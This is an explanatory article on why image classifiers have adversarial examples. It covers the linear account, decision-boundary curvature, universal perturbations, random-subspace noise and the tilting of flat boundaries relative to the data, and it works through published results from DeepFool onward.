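# Geometric explanations of adversarial examples: local boundary curvature and global classifier properties

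## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries, and what counts as a local or a global explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, while a person still sees the same class. The usual examples are photographs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture of a whale with a very faint pattern added. The network labels the original "whale" and the altered copy "turtle".

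Two groups independently discovered adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Attacks on spam filters go back to 2004, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, but researchers then were not looking for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. The 2013 result was surprising because the networks classified new photographs well, so one would have expected them to give an almost identical photograph the same label.

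In 2020, Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted explanation of adversarial examples, and a master's thesis by Gurevicius (2025), *Adversarial examples, theory and evidence in computer vision*, still describes a fragmented field without a unified theory. Many of the proposed explanations are geometric, concerning the shape or position of the surface that separates one class from another, or the space that surface lies in.

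### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers (for an image, the pixel intensities), and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. For the correct class and one rival, let F(x) be the correct class's logit minus the rival's, so that F is positive wherever the correct class has the higher logit and negative wherever the rival does. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where F is zero. With many classes, there is one such boundary for each rival, and a correctly classified input stays correctly classified as long as it crosses none of them.

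A norm measures the size of a change. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. Neither matches human perception well. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that changing one corner pixel by a given amount has the same l-infinity norm as changing every pixel by that amount. People would not find the two changes equally visible.

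The boundary distance r of an input is the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that carries it across the decision boundary. Nobody can compute r exactly for a deep network of any reasonable size, so researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches for a short change that crosses the boundary. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on r, because a shorter change may exist. In the l2 norm, the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle, which provides a partial check on the result. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) applied this check to the widely used DeepFool attack and found that its changes do not necessarily meet the boundary at a right angle, so they are not necessarily the shortest.

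Robust accuracy has the same weakness. It is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated norm bound, and a better attack can only lower it. The usual way to raise it is adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. At each step, an attack searches for the change within the bound that most increases the classifier's loss (its numerical measure of error), and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input.

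### The linear case, worked through

Suppose F is linear, so F(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each component of x multiplied by its weight. The boundary is then flat. Adding a change r to the input gives F(x + r) = F(x) + w·r, so the input reaches the boundary when w·r = −F(x). We then need to find the shortest r that satisfies this equation.

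In the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the effect of any change: |w·r| is at most the l2 norm of w times the l2 norm of r. A change that points straight along w attains the cap. In the l-infinity norm, if no coordinate moves by more than ε, the most that w·r can reach is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is the l1 norm of w. Here the optimal change moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The two boundary distances are therefore

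r (l2) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

r (l-infinity) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

The second formula implies that many tiny changes to the inputs can together affect F more than one large change. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 inputs. If intensities run from 0 to 1 and every weight has the same size m, raising one input from 0 to 1 changes F by m. Shifting all 3,072 inputs by 1/255, a single step on the usual 8-bit scale, with signs chosen so that their effects on F add up, changes F by 3,072/255 times m, or about 12m. This second change is hard to see, and its l2 length is only 0.22, compared with 1 for the first.

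If the directions are instead random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in F is around 0.22m, smaller by a factor of 55, the square root of 3,072. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the general result that, for a linear classifier, random noise has to be larger than the adversarial distance by a factor of order √d before it causes an error. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise even when its decision boundary is very close to the input.

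Deep networks are not linear, but F has a gradient (the list of its slopes with respect to each input coordinate) at every ordinary point, and near that point the gradient can take the place of w in the linear formulas. DeepFool repeatedly treats F as linear, steps to where the boundary would be under that approximation, and recomputes the gradient. How well the linear formulas describe a real network depends on how close F is to linear between the input and the boundary, and on how the boundary curves.

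### What an explanation has to account for

Adversarial changes can be small relative to the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average change that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool needed to alter a network's classification was 0.19% of the image's l2 norm for GoogLeNet and 0.27% for CaffeNet. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, the averages for two small networks were 11% and 20%. An explanation should account for this whole range, not only its low end.

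An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. When they tested a network from the second half on images altered by the smallest changes that fooled a network from the first, it misclassified 5.9% of the digits, not much more than the 2.4% it misclassified under random noise of similar size. When they scaled up the same changes by about two thirds, to a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% under equally large random noise. The smallest changes that fool a network are therefore fairly specific to it, but the directions of those changes are much less specific.

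A *universal perturbation* is a single change that causes errors on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one for each of six ImageNet networks, capping its l-infinity norm at 10, compared with about 250 for an average image. Each perturbation changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of images not used to build it, depending on the network. The one built for VGG-19 also worked on more than half the images for every other network they tried. Reshuffling the images used to build a perturbation produced other universal perturbations for the same network, nearly perpendicular to one another.

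Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images of digits, with a standard deviation as large as the whole intensity range. A person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. A similar gap is expected even for linear classifiers. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstands at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change.

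Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial training on a digit classifier and reduced its error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. These early figures come from a weak, one-step attack, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a strong one. An explanation of adversarial examples needs to account for why adversarial training helped so much more than noise, and why it is only a partial defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on its universal perturbations, then computed a new one, which still changed the label of 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

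### The first two explanations

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling almost never hits but which lie near virtually every input. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of turning up in a random draw from the real line but are arbitrarily close to every point on it. Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. It would pass any random test, even though there would be errors arbitrarily close to every number.

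The pocket explanation accounts for high test accuracy and tolerance of noise. It doesn't explain where the pockets come from, apart from a suggestion that very non-linear functions might have them. It also makes transfer hard to understand, since separately trained networks would need pockets in the same places. Some results in the 2013 paper fit it poorly. Plain linear classifiers on MNIST misclassified images after average changes of 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. The least regularised linear classifier was about as fragile as the networks, even though a linear boundary between two classes is flat and has no pockets.

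Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but this lets many tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. The researchers tested this explanation with a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack caused error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The researchers also found errors over long unbroken stretches along the attack direction, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

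The linear account explains transfer better. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they are vulnerable in the same directions and should make similar mistakes. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. A perturbation along a shared direction of weakness would also fool the networks on many different images, a conclusion Goodfellow and colleagues drew two years before anyone published a universal perturbation for ImageNet.

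Tanay and Griffin objected that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. Their counterexample uses images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. If the weights are exactly 0 and 1 and the boundary lies midway between the classes, a black image has |F| = 2,500 and the l1 norm of w is 5,000, so the l-infinity formula gives r = 0.5. A perturbation of that size must turn every pixel on the right mid-grey to reach the boundary, and a person could not name the class of the resulting image either. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, despite having 10,000 inputs.

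They also enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50. The change needed to fool 99% of test digits stayed at about 0.16 per pixel, because |F| grew along with ‖w‖₁, the weights' total effect. This refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes a classifier fragile, though perhaps not the more careful version of that claim. Interpolated pixels repeat what their neighbours already show, so they add evidence and weight in proportion. Inputs that add weight but hardly any evidence would shrink the ratio |F|/‖w‖₁, and the experiment doesn't rule out such inputs.

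*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the other half of the hypothesis, near-linearity. A network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, is exactly linear within each of many small regions. The paper counted the regions along straight lines through the input space and found more of them in the fast-gradient-sign direction than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does falsify the strict form, in which an input and its adversarial example share one linear region. But a region count does not measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next, and the network can still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions of similar slope. Serban and colleagues conclude that linearity is not the whole cause but that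 the evidence is too thin to reject it, which seems about right.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation depends only on how the classifier F behaves in a small ball around a single input. The standard example is boundary curvature. If the boundary near an input curves toward it, other classes are closer to that input than they would be if the boundary were flat.

A global explanation attributes adversarial examples to a property of the whole classifier, its feature space or its data distribution. Serban and colleagues describe one from Justin Gilmer and co-workers, who used synthetic data whose geometry they knew exactly. Whenever their classifier had even a slight test error, most of the inputs it classified correctly were close to one it misclassified. Gilmer's group attributed this to the high-dimensional geometry of the data, an explanation that doesn't rely on any feature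 of the boundary at a particular input.

Some explanations combine local and global properties. Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the sheet of space that the data occupy. This depends on the local distance to the boundary and on the boundary's global position relative to the data. The linearity hypothesis is also mixed, since it combines the slope of F at a point with the number of input dimensions. Gurevicius instead divides theories by whether they attribute adversarial examples to the model or to the data. Explanations based on the model can be local or global. Curvature and weight sparsity (the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero) are both properties of the model, but curvature is local and sparsity is global.

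Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same classifier. Boundary distance is defined at a single input, so a global cause has to act by bringing the boundary close to individual inputs, and it may do this through the same curvature that a local explanation would cite. The two explanations predict different results from reshaping F around the training inputs. Reshaping should be enough to remove the nearby errors if local geometry is their cause, but if that geometry is only the local form of a global property, errors should remain close to those inputs in some other direction.

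## The local view: how a curved boundary brings other classes closer

For a linear classifier, the boundary distance r and the direction of w determine how far away the boundary is in every other direction. A change at an angle θ to the shortest one must be 1/cos θ times as long to reach the boundary, and a change at a right angle to it never does. If the boundary bends toward the input, changes that would run parallel to a flat boundary reach the curved one. This effect is easy to overstate, because "curvature" means several different things in this literature and bending shortens some distances far more than others.

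### Measuring how sharply a boundary bends

Let z be the boundary point nearest to an input x. The gradient ∇F at z is perpendicular to the boundary. It points toward x because F is positive on x's side. The directions perpendicular to ∇F are the tangent directions, and they span the flat surface that best fits the boundary at z.

The second derivatives of F form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H. For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope of F along v changes as one moves along v. At z the slope along any tangent direction is zero, so moving a short distance t along v changes F by about ½t²vᵀHv. Getting back to the boundary, where F is zero, then takes a step of −½t²vᵀHv/‖∇F‖ along the gradient. The boundary therefore departs from its tangent surface by ½kt², where

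k(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

Here k is the curvature of the boundary along v, and 1/k is the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best in that direction. The minus sign makes k positive when the boundary bows toward the input. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula without the minus sign, so anyone comparing papers has to check each one's sign convention.

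The principal curvatures are computed from the same gradient and Hessian. Let P be the matrix that removes from any vector its component along ∇F. The matrix −PHP/‖∇F‖ describes how the boundary bends along tangent directions. Its eigenvectors (the directions it stretches without turning) are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches them) are the principal curvatures. There are d − 1 of these, or 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 image. The curvature along any other tangent direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, and the expected curvature along a random tangent direction is their mean.

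The projection P matters because F can be curved even when its boundary is flat. For example, F(x) = exp(w·x + b) − 1 has the same boundary as a linear classifier, the plane w·x + b = 0, but its Hessian there is the nonzero matrix wwᵀ. This curvature lies entirely along w, so P removes it. The usual two-class training loss, log(1 + exp(−F)), is curved even when F is linear. Measuring the loss's Hessian is therefore different from measuring the boundary's curvature, although papers on the subject often switch between the two.

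Networks of rectified linear units are piecewise linear, so their boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The Hessian of F is zero almost everywhere and doesn't capture the bending at the creases. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead compare the gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which averages over the creases in between. Any curvature figure for such a network therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured.

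*Robustness of classifiers* defines the curvature of a boundary without derivatives. At each boundary point, it considers the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature, κ, is 1 divided by the smallest radius of any of these balls, so it is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. Because κ is a worst case over every point, every direction and both sides, one sharp bend far from any data can make it large. At a crease, no ball fits on the inside and κ is infinite, which is why the paper's theorems assume a smooth boundary.

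### Moving sideways

Suppose that x is at distance r from z, and that someone changes x along a tangent direction v, parallel to the tangent surface. If the boundary is flat, this change never meets it. If the boundary has curvature k toward the input, it rises by ½kt² after a distance t, and the two meet when ½kt² = r, at

t = √(2r/k)

This treats the boundary as a parabola. For a circular arc, the meeting point is slightly closer, at √(2r/k − r²). With r = 1, the distances are as follows.

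| Curvature k | Distance, parabola | Distance, circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never met | never met |
| 0.02 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

A boundary with a curvature of 0.02 would look nearly flat in a picture, because its best-fitting circle has a radius 50 times the boundary distance. But even this slight bending means that a change of 10r causes an error in a direction that would be completely safe if the boundary were flat.

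The table stops at k = 1 because the boundary can only bend so sharply toward x at z. Since z is the nearest boundary point, the boundary cannot enter the ball of radius r around x. The ball's surface has curvature 1/r, so that is the most the boundary can curve toward x at z. At this limit, sideways changes are as effective as the shortest change, but not more effective.

The boundary distance r is the same in every row. Curvature at the nearest boundary point therefore reveals a lot about how many directions are dangerous and how dangerous they are, but very little about why r is small.

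### Predicting r from the gradient and the curvature

To find out what makes r small, one has to start from the classifier's behaviour at x and predict how far away the boundary is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do this for the loss in a two-class problem. The classifier errs once the loss reaches some threshold (log 2 for the loss above). Let c be the gap between the loss at x and the threshold, g the length of the loss's gradient at x, and v the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which they assume is not negative. They approximate the loss near x by a quadratic. A change of length α then raises the loss by at most gα + ½vα², because the first term is largest along the gradient and the second along the top eigenvector. No change can cause an error until this sum reaches c, and solving for α gives

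r ≥ (g/v)(√(1 + 2vc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the right-hand side approaches the linear prediction, c/g = 1, as v goes to zero. It falls to 0.5 at v = 4 and to 0.33 at v = 12. For a given gradient and gap, more curvature allows a shorter adversarial change.

This is a lower bound. The paper also derives an upper bound by considering a change along the top eigenvector. It uses the same formula, with g replaced by the component of the gradient along that eigenvector. The two bounds are equal when the gradient and the eigenvector point the same way. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. With a cosine of 0.43, r lies between 0.50 and 0.61 for v = 4, and between 0.33 and 0.37 for v = 12. So the bounds are fairly tight, provided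 that the quadratic describes the loss well.

Without that proviso, the formula can overestimate the distance to the boundary. For example, if a linear classifier has ‖w‖ = 1 and an input has F(x) = 3, then r is exactly 3. The loss at this input has a gap of 0.645, a gradient of length 0.047 and a curvature of 0.045. From these values, the formula gives a lower bound of 4.4, well above the true distance, because the loss steepens on the way to the boundary faster than its curvature at x would indicate. The same formula gives the correct answer, 3, when applied to F instead of the loss.

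A guarantee needs a limit on curvature that holds everywhere between the input and the boundary. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits from the layers of a network and uses them to compute certified radii, which are distances within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, the limit for the whole network is the sum of terms for the individual layers.

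The formula also gives larger distances for smaller gradients, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn against concluding that shrinking the gradients makes a network robust. Small gradients may only make it harder for gradient-based attacks to find short adversarial changes that still exist.

The curvature in this bound is that of the loss, which can be curved even when the boundary is flat, as it is for the linear classifier above. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the top eigenvector, and in that case r is shorter because the loss steepens on the way to the boundary. The paper illustrates this effect with a curve in one dimension, where the boundary is a single point and so cannot curve. Since the measured cosines are well above chance, a good part of the loss curvature in real networks seems to be steepening of this kind.

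When the top eigenvector is perpendicular to the gradient, the reduction in distance comes from boundary curvature. The upper bound then becomes √(2c/v), which is the sideways formula √(2r/k) with c/g in place of r and v/g in place of k. Bending can reduce r, as in the example F = 1 − a − 2b², where a is the distance moved straight toward the boundary and b is the distance moved sideways. The gradient at the input predicts r = 1. The boundary point straight ahead is at distance 1, but the boundary's curvature there is 4, far above the limit of 1/r, so that point cannot be the nearest. The nearest points lie to either side at a distance of 0.66, where the boundary's curvature is only 0.22.

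Sharp bending can therefore bring the boundary closer than the distance estimated from the gradient. But researchers who measure curvature at the nearest boundary point will find little of this bending, because the nearest point has moved to a flatter part of the boundary.

### Random directions and random subspaces

In a space of high dimension d, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing toward it. This is why, in the linear case, random noise must be about √d times larger than an adversarial change to alter the classifier's answer. *Robustness of classifiers* extends this to what it calls semi-random noise, where an attacker looks for the shortest change that alters the answer within a random subspace of m dimensions. With m = 1 this is ordinary random noise, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack.

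For a flat boundary, the attacker's best direction within the subspace is the projection of the boundary's normal onto it. Projecting a vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace leaves about √(m/d) of its length, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about √(d/m) times r. For a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is again about 55r along a single random direction, and about 7.8r in a random 50-dimensional subspace. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it is about 10r for any d.

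The paper then shows that the same rule holds for curved boundaries if they are flat enough. The proof compares the boundary with its tangent surface. Along a line at angle θ to the shortest change, a circle of curvature κ is farther away than its tangent by at most a fraction 2.25·rκ·tan²θ, or closer by at most 0.625·rκ·tan²θ. In a random subspace, tan²θ is about d/m, so the correction stays small only if rκ is small compared with m/d. The theorem accordingly requires

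κr ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on how much certainty one wants, and is close to 1 for large m. If the boundary with every nearby rival class satisfies this, the distance within the subspace is, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m)·r, apart from further constants that also approach 1 as m grows.

The requirement is strict. With d = 3,072 and m = 50, the radius of curvature must be nearly 600 times r for a two-class guarantee to hold with 80% probability. For a single random direction (m = 1), it must be about 17 million times r, because ζ is enormous. The theorem as proved can hardly apply to ordinary random noise on a real network, so the evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

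The √(d/m) rule matched the experiments well. The researchers tested it on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images per network. They divided the measured distance within a random subspace by the predicted distance. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as m fell from d to d/100. For the smaller networks, the spread grew as m fell, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on MNIST at m = d/100. The smallest subspaces still had about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and about 1,500 for ImageNet, so the ratios don't directly test the rule for a single random direction.

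They also constructed a subspace by hand from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m equal to 228, for which the rule predicts a distance of about 15r. A combination of these words changed the network's answer, and the altered image looked the same as the original. A later review, *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), concludes that very diverse small changes can fool deep networks, because such changes exist in random subspaces with far fewer dimensions than the input.

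*Robustness of classifiers* takes the accuracy of the rule as evidence that the boundaries have small curvature, and supports this with two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked flat except at the junctions between different classes. This inference is weaker than it looks, because small κ is sufficient for the rule but not necessary. Suppose that r = 1 and d = 3,072, and that the boundary has curvature 0.02 toward the input in every tangent direction. A typical random direction would then meet the boundary at a distance of about 9 instead of 55, and the rule would fail badly. If instead one principal curvature is 0.5 and the other 3,070 are zero, the average curvature along a random direction is 0.5/3,071, and the typical distance is about 46. The rule is then still nearly accurate, even though κ is hundreds of times larger than the theorem allows at m = 50. The experiments are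 therefore evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat on average, but the boundaries could still bend sharply in a few directions.

The theorem explains the contrast between random and adversarial changes, and the less obvious fact that an attacker needs to control only a small share of the dimensions. It does not explain why r is small, because it takes r as given and relates other distances to it.

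### One change for many images

The case for curvature is strongest for universal perturbations, which are single changes that each fool many images. Such a change cannot point straight at the nearest boundary for every image. For most images it has to reach the boundary at a large angle to the shortest route, where curvature matters. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) prove one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones, then test which describes real networks. For simplicity, they scale every image's distance to the boundary to r = 1.

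In the flat model, the boundary near each image lies in a plane perpendicular to that image's shortest adversarial change. The theorem assumes that these shortest changes, taken over all images, lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions. There is then a single change of length at most

√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

that alters the label of all but a fraction δ of the images, where e is 2.718 and ξ measures how far the shortest changes stick out of the subspace. The proof draws a random vector from the subspace. Its component along any one image's shortest change is typically 1/√m of its length, so a vector somewhat longer than √m crosses most of the boundaries. If a random vector fools a certain share of images on average, at least one vector must fool that share or more.

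Under the theorem for flat boundaries, either adding or subtracting the vector fools each image, but which one works depends on the image. With a linear classifier and two balanced classes, adding the vector pushes one class over the boundary and the other farther from it, so addition alone can fool only half of the images.

The flat model also allows universal perturbations far larger than the ones that actually work. For a linear classifier with L classes, the perpendiculars to the boundaries are differences between the classes' weight vectors, so they span at most L − 1 dimensions. With ten classes and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 25r. In deep networks, the perpendiculars typically span more dimensions than there are classes. At m = 50, the bound is 58r, about as far as random noise must go to reach a flat boundary on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude from this gap in size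 that the flat model is at best a partial explanation.

The curved model makes no assumption about the perpendiculars. It assumes instead that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends toward the input along most directions, and that this is true of nearly every image. The bend has to persist, so that in the plane containing the image's shortest change and the chosen direction, the boundary stays inside a disc out to the full length of the perturbation. There is then a single vector of length at most

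√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools all but a fraction δ + β of the images, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that don't bend enough. The κ in this formula is half of the k defined earlier, because their quadratic leaves out the usual factor of ½. The second term is therefore the sideways distance √(2r/k) once more. The first term covers the risk that the vector happens to point partly away from an image's boundary, and it shrinks as m grows.

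For k = 0.5, m = 50 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 3.2r, compared with 58r in the flat model. For k = 0.02 it is 40r, so the bound is much smaller than in the flat model only if the shared bending is substantial. The sign of v no longer matters, because a boundary that bends toward the input along v also bends toward it along −v.

To test the theorem's assumption, the researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They found the boundary point nearest each image, averaged the projected Hessians at those points, and took the subspace spanned by the m directions with the largest average curvature toward the input. When m was small, the boundary also curved toward the input on average along random directions from this subspace at the boundary points nearest 1,000 new images.

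The theorem also implies a simple attack that uses a random vector from the subspace. The researchers scaled such vectors to one fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. The vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. Perturbations from the original iterative algorithm did about as well, but that algorithm needs at least 2,000 training images, while this method used 100. Vectors drawn from the subspace containing the shortest changes, which would be the best choice under the flat model, did not reach such high rates. This comparison is the best evidence that curvature contributes something beyond shared slopes, though it comes from one small network.

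They also ran the check in the other direction. They computed universal perturbations with the original algorithm, which does not use curvature, and plotted slices of the boundary along them for LeNet and for CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. The boundary bent strongly toward the input in these slices but was close to flat in slices along random directions.

The shared subspace also explains several other facts about universal perturbations. A subspace with even a few dozen dimensions contains many nearly perpendicular vectors, so one network has many different universal perturbations. Retraining on some of them provides little protection because the others still work. When the researchers compared the subspaces of LeNet and another CIFAR-10 network, Network-in-Network, some directions nearly coincided, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

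### The directions that bend

The shared curved directions also matter for ordinary adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most sharply curved principal directions for 100 training images, whether the curvature was positive or negative, and extracted 200 directions that these images had in common. Noise within the span of these directions caused far more errors in LeNet than noise of the same size perpendicular to that span.

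They then measured how much of a vector's length lies in that span. For a random vector it was 25%, as expected for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. For adversarial changes it was 64% for LeNet and 60% for Network-in-Network, and for the difference between two random images it was only about 10%. In terms of squared length, about 40% of an adversarial change lies in less than 7% of the dimensions.

An image's shortest adversarial change is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it arrives, so it is perpendicular to every principal direction there. The overlap between shortest changes and directions of bending must come from different images, with the boundary near one image bending along the direction of another's shortest change. This makes geometric sense because moving along a direction in which a surface bends turns the surface's perpendicular toward or away from that direction.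 The same small set of directions can therefore include both the shortest changes and the directions in which the boundary bends.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, examined how moving along these directions changes the network's scores. They found the principal directions separately for each class, using the boundary points where images of other classes cross into it. If the curved model holds over a wide enough range, moving along a direction in which the boundary bends toward the input should push images of every other class into the target class. Moving along one in which it bends away should push images out of the target class, and flat directions should have almost no effect.

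These results held on four combinations of network and dataset. The effect grew steadily with the size of the change. Along the curved directions, the class score was often roughly symmetric, so adding and subtracting the same pattern had similar effects. A classifier that was linear along these directions would respond in opposite ways to the two, so the symmetry is good evidence for the curved model over the flat one. In one example, faint diamond-shaped stripes made Network-in-Network classify a deer as a frog whether the stripes were added or subtracted, and the effect depended little on the starting image.

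In the same experiments, Jetley and colleagues found that the directions along which the networks were most vulnerable were also the ones they used to classify ordinary images, which makes the boundary's curvature look less like a defect. They argue that suppressing a network's response to those directions cannot preserve its full accuracy. The stripes that make the network mistake a deer for a frog, which a person would ignore, also help it recognise frogs.

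## The intermediate view: boundaries that run close to the data

Even a flat boundary can pass very near every image in a dataset and still classify them all correctly, if the images fill only a thin slice of the input space and the boundary runs nearly parallel to that slice. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this possibility. They combine a local property, the boundary's position near an input, with two global ones, the shape of the data and the way training sets the weights.

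Natural images seem to lie near a low-dimensional set in the space of possible images, called the data manifold. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a dataset varies most. They found that 95% of the variance was contained in 216 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 of 784 for MNIST. A change along the manifold is called on-manifold, and a change perpendicular to it is called off-manifold.

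### Tilting a flat boundary

Suppose one class sits at the point (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and a classifier separates them with a straight line through the origin. If the line's perpendicular makes an angle t with the first axis, the score is F = x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t, and each point is a distance cos t from the line. Both points stay on the correct side for any t below 90°, so accuracy doesn't change, but the distance falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5 at 60° and 0.1 at about 84°.

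Dividing F by cos t does not move the boundary and gives F = x₁ + x₂ tan t. The two classes now score 1 and −1 for every t. The data determine the slope of F along the first axis but not the slope along the second, which alone determines the boundary's tilt.

Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, which limits how far an accurate classifier's boundary can tilt. If the points in each class also scatter along the second axis with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 60° boundary still makes practically no errors, but the 84° boundary misclassifies about 2% of the points. An accurate classifier can therefore have very small boundary distances only if the data hardly vary in some directions.

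Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average image is closer. To measure how strong another classifier's adversarial examples are, they reflect one class's average in its boundary, as in a mirror. If the reflection lands on the other class's average, the adversarial examples are as weak as they can be. If it lands close to where it started, they are strong. The adversarial strength is

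arctan(distance from the reflection to the other average / distance from the reflection to the original average)

When the boundary passes near the midpoint between the averages, this is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. In the two-point example, this angle is t.

They also calculated how many labels change when the boundary tilts. Suppose the data are normally distributed and their variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of their variance in the original direction. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the variance in that direction is zero, no labels change.

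### Overfitting and regularisation

This shows that a boundary can tilt with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained support vector machines, which look for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and varied the regularisation (the penalty on large weights). The weight vector was 4° from that of the nearest-centroid classifier under the strongest regularisation and 83° away under the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so tilting the boundary made the classifier more accurate up to a point, after which further tilt only fitted accidents of the training set. This further tilt was mostly along directions in which the digits vary little.

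Tanay and Griffin found the same thing in their artificial problem, where half of each image is noise and the other half is black or white. After they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, a regularised classifier tilted by only 3°, but an unregularised one tilted by 87° to fit the noise images. The adversarial changes for the unregularised classifier were faint and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks. Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit through a non-linear version of the same tilting, but they did not measure any tilt in a deep network.

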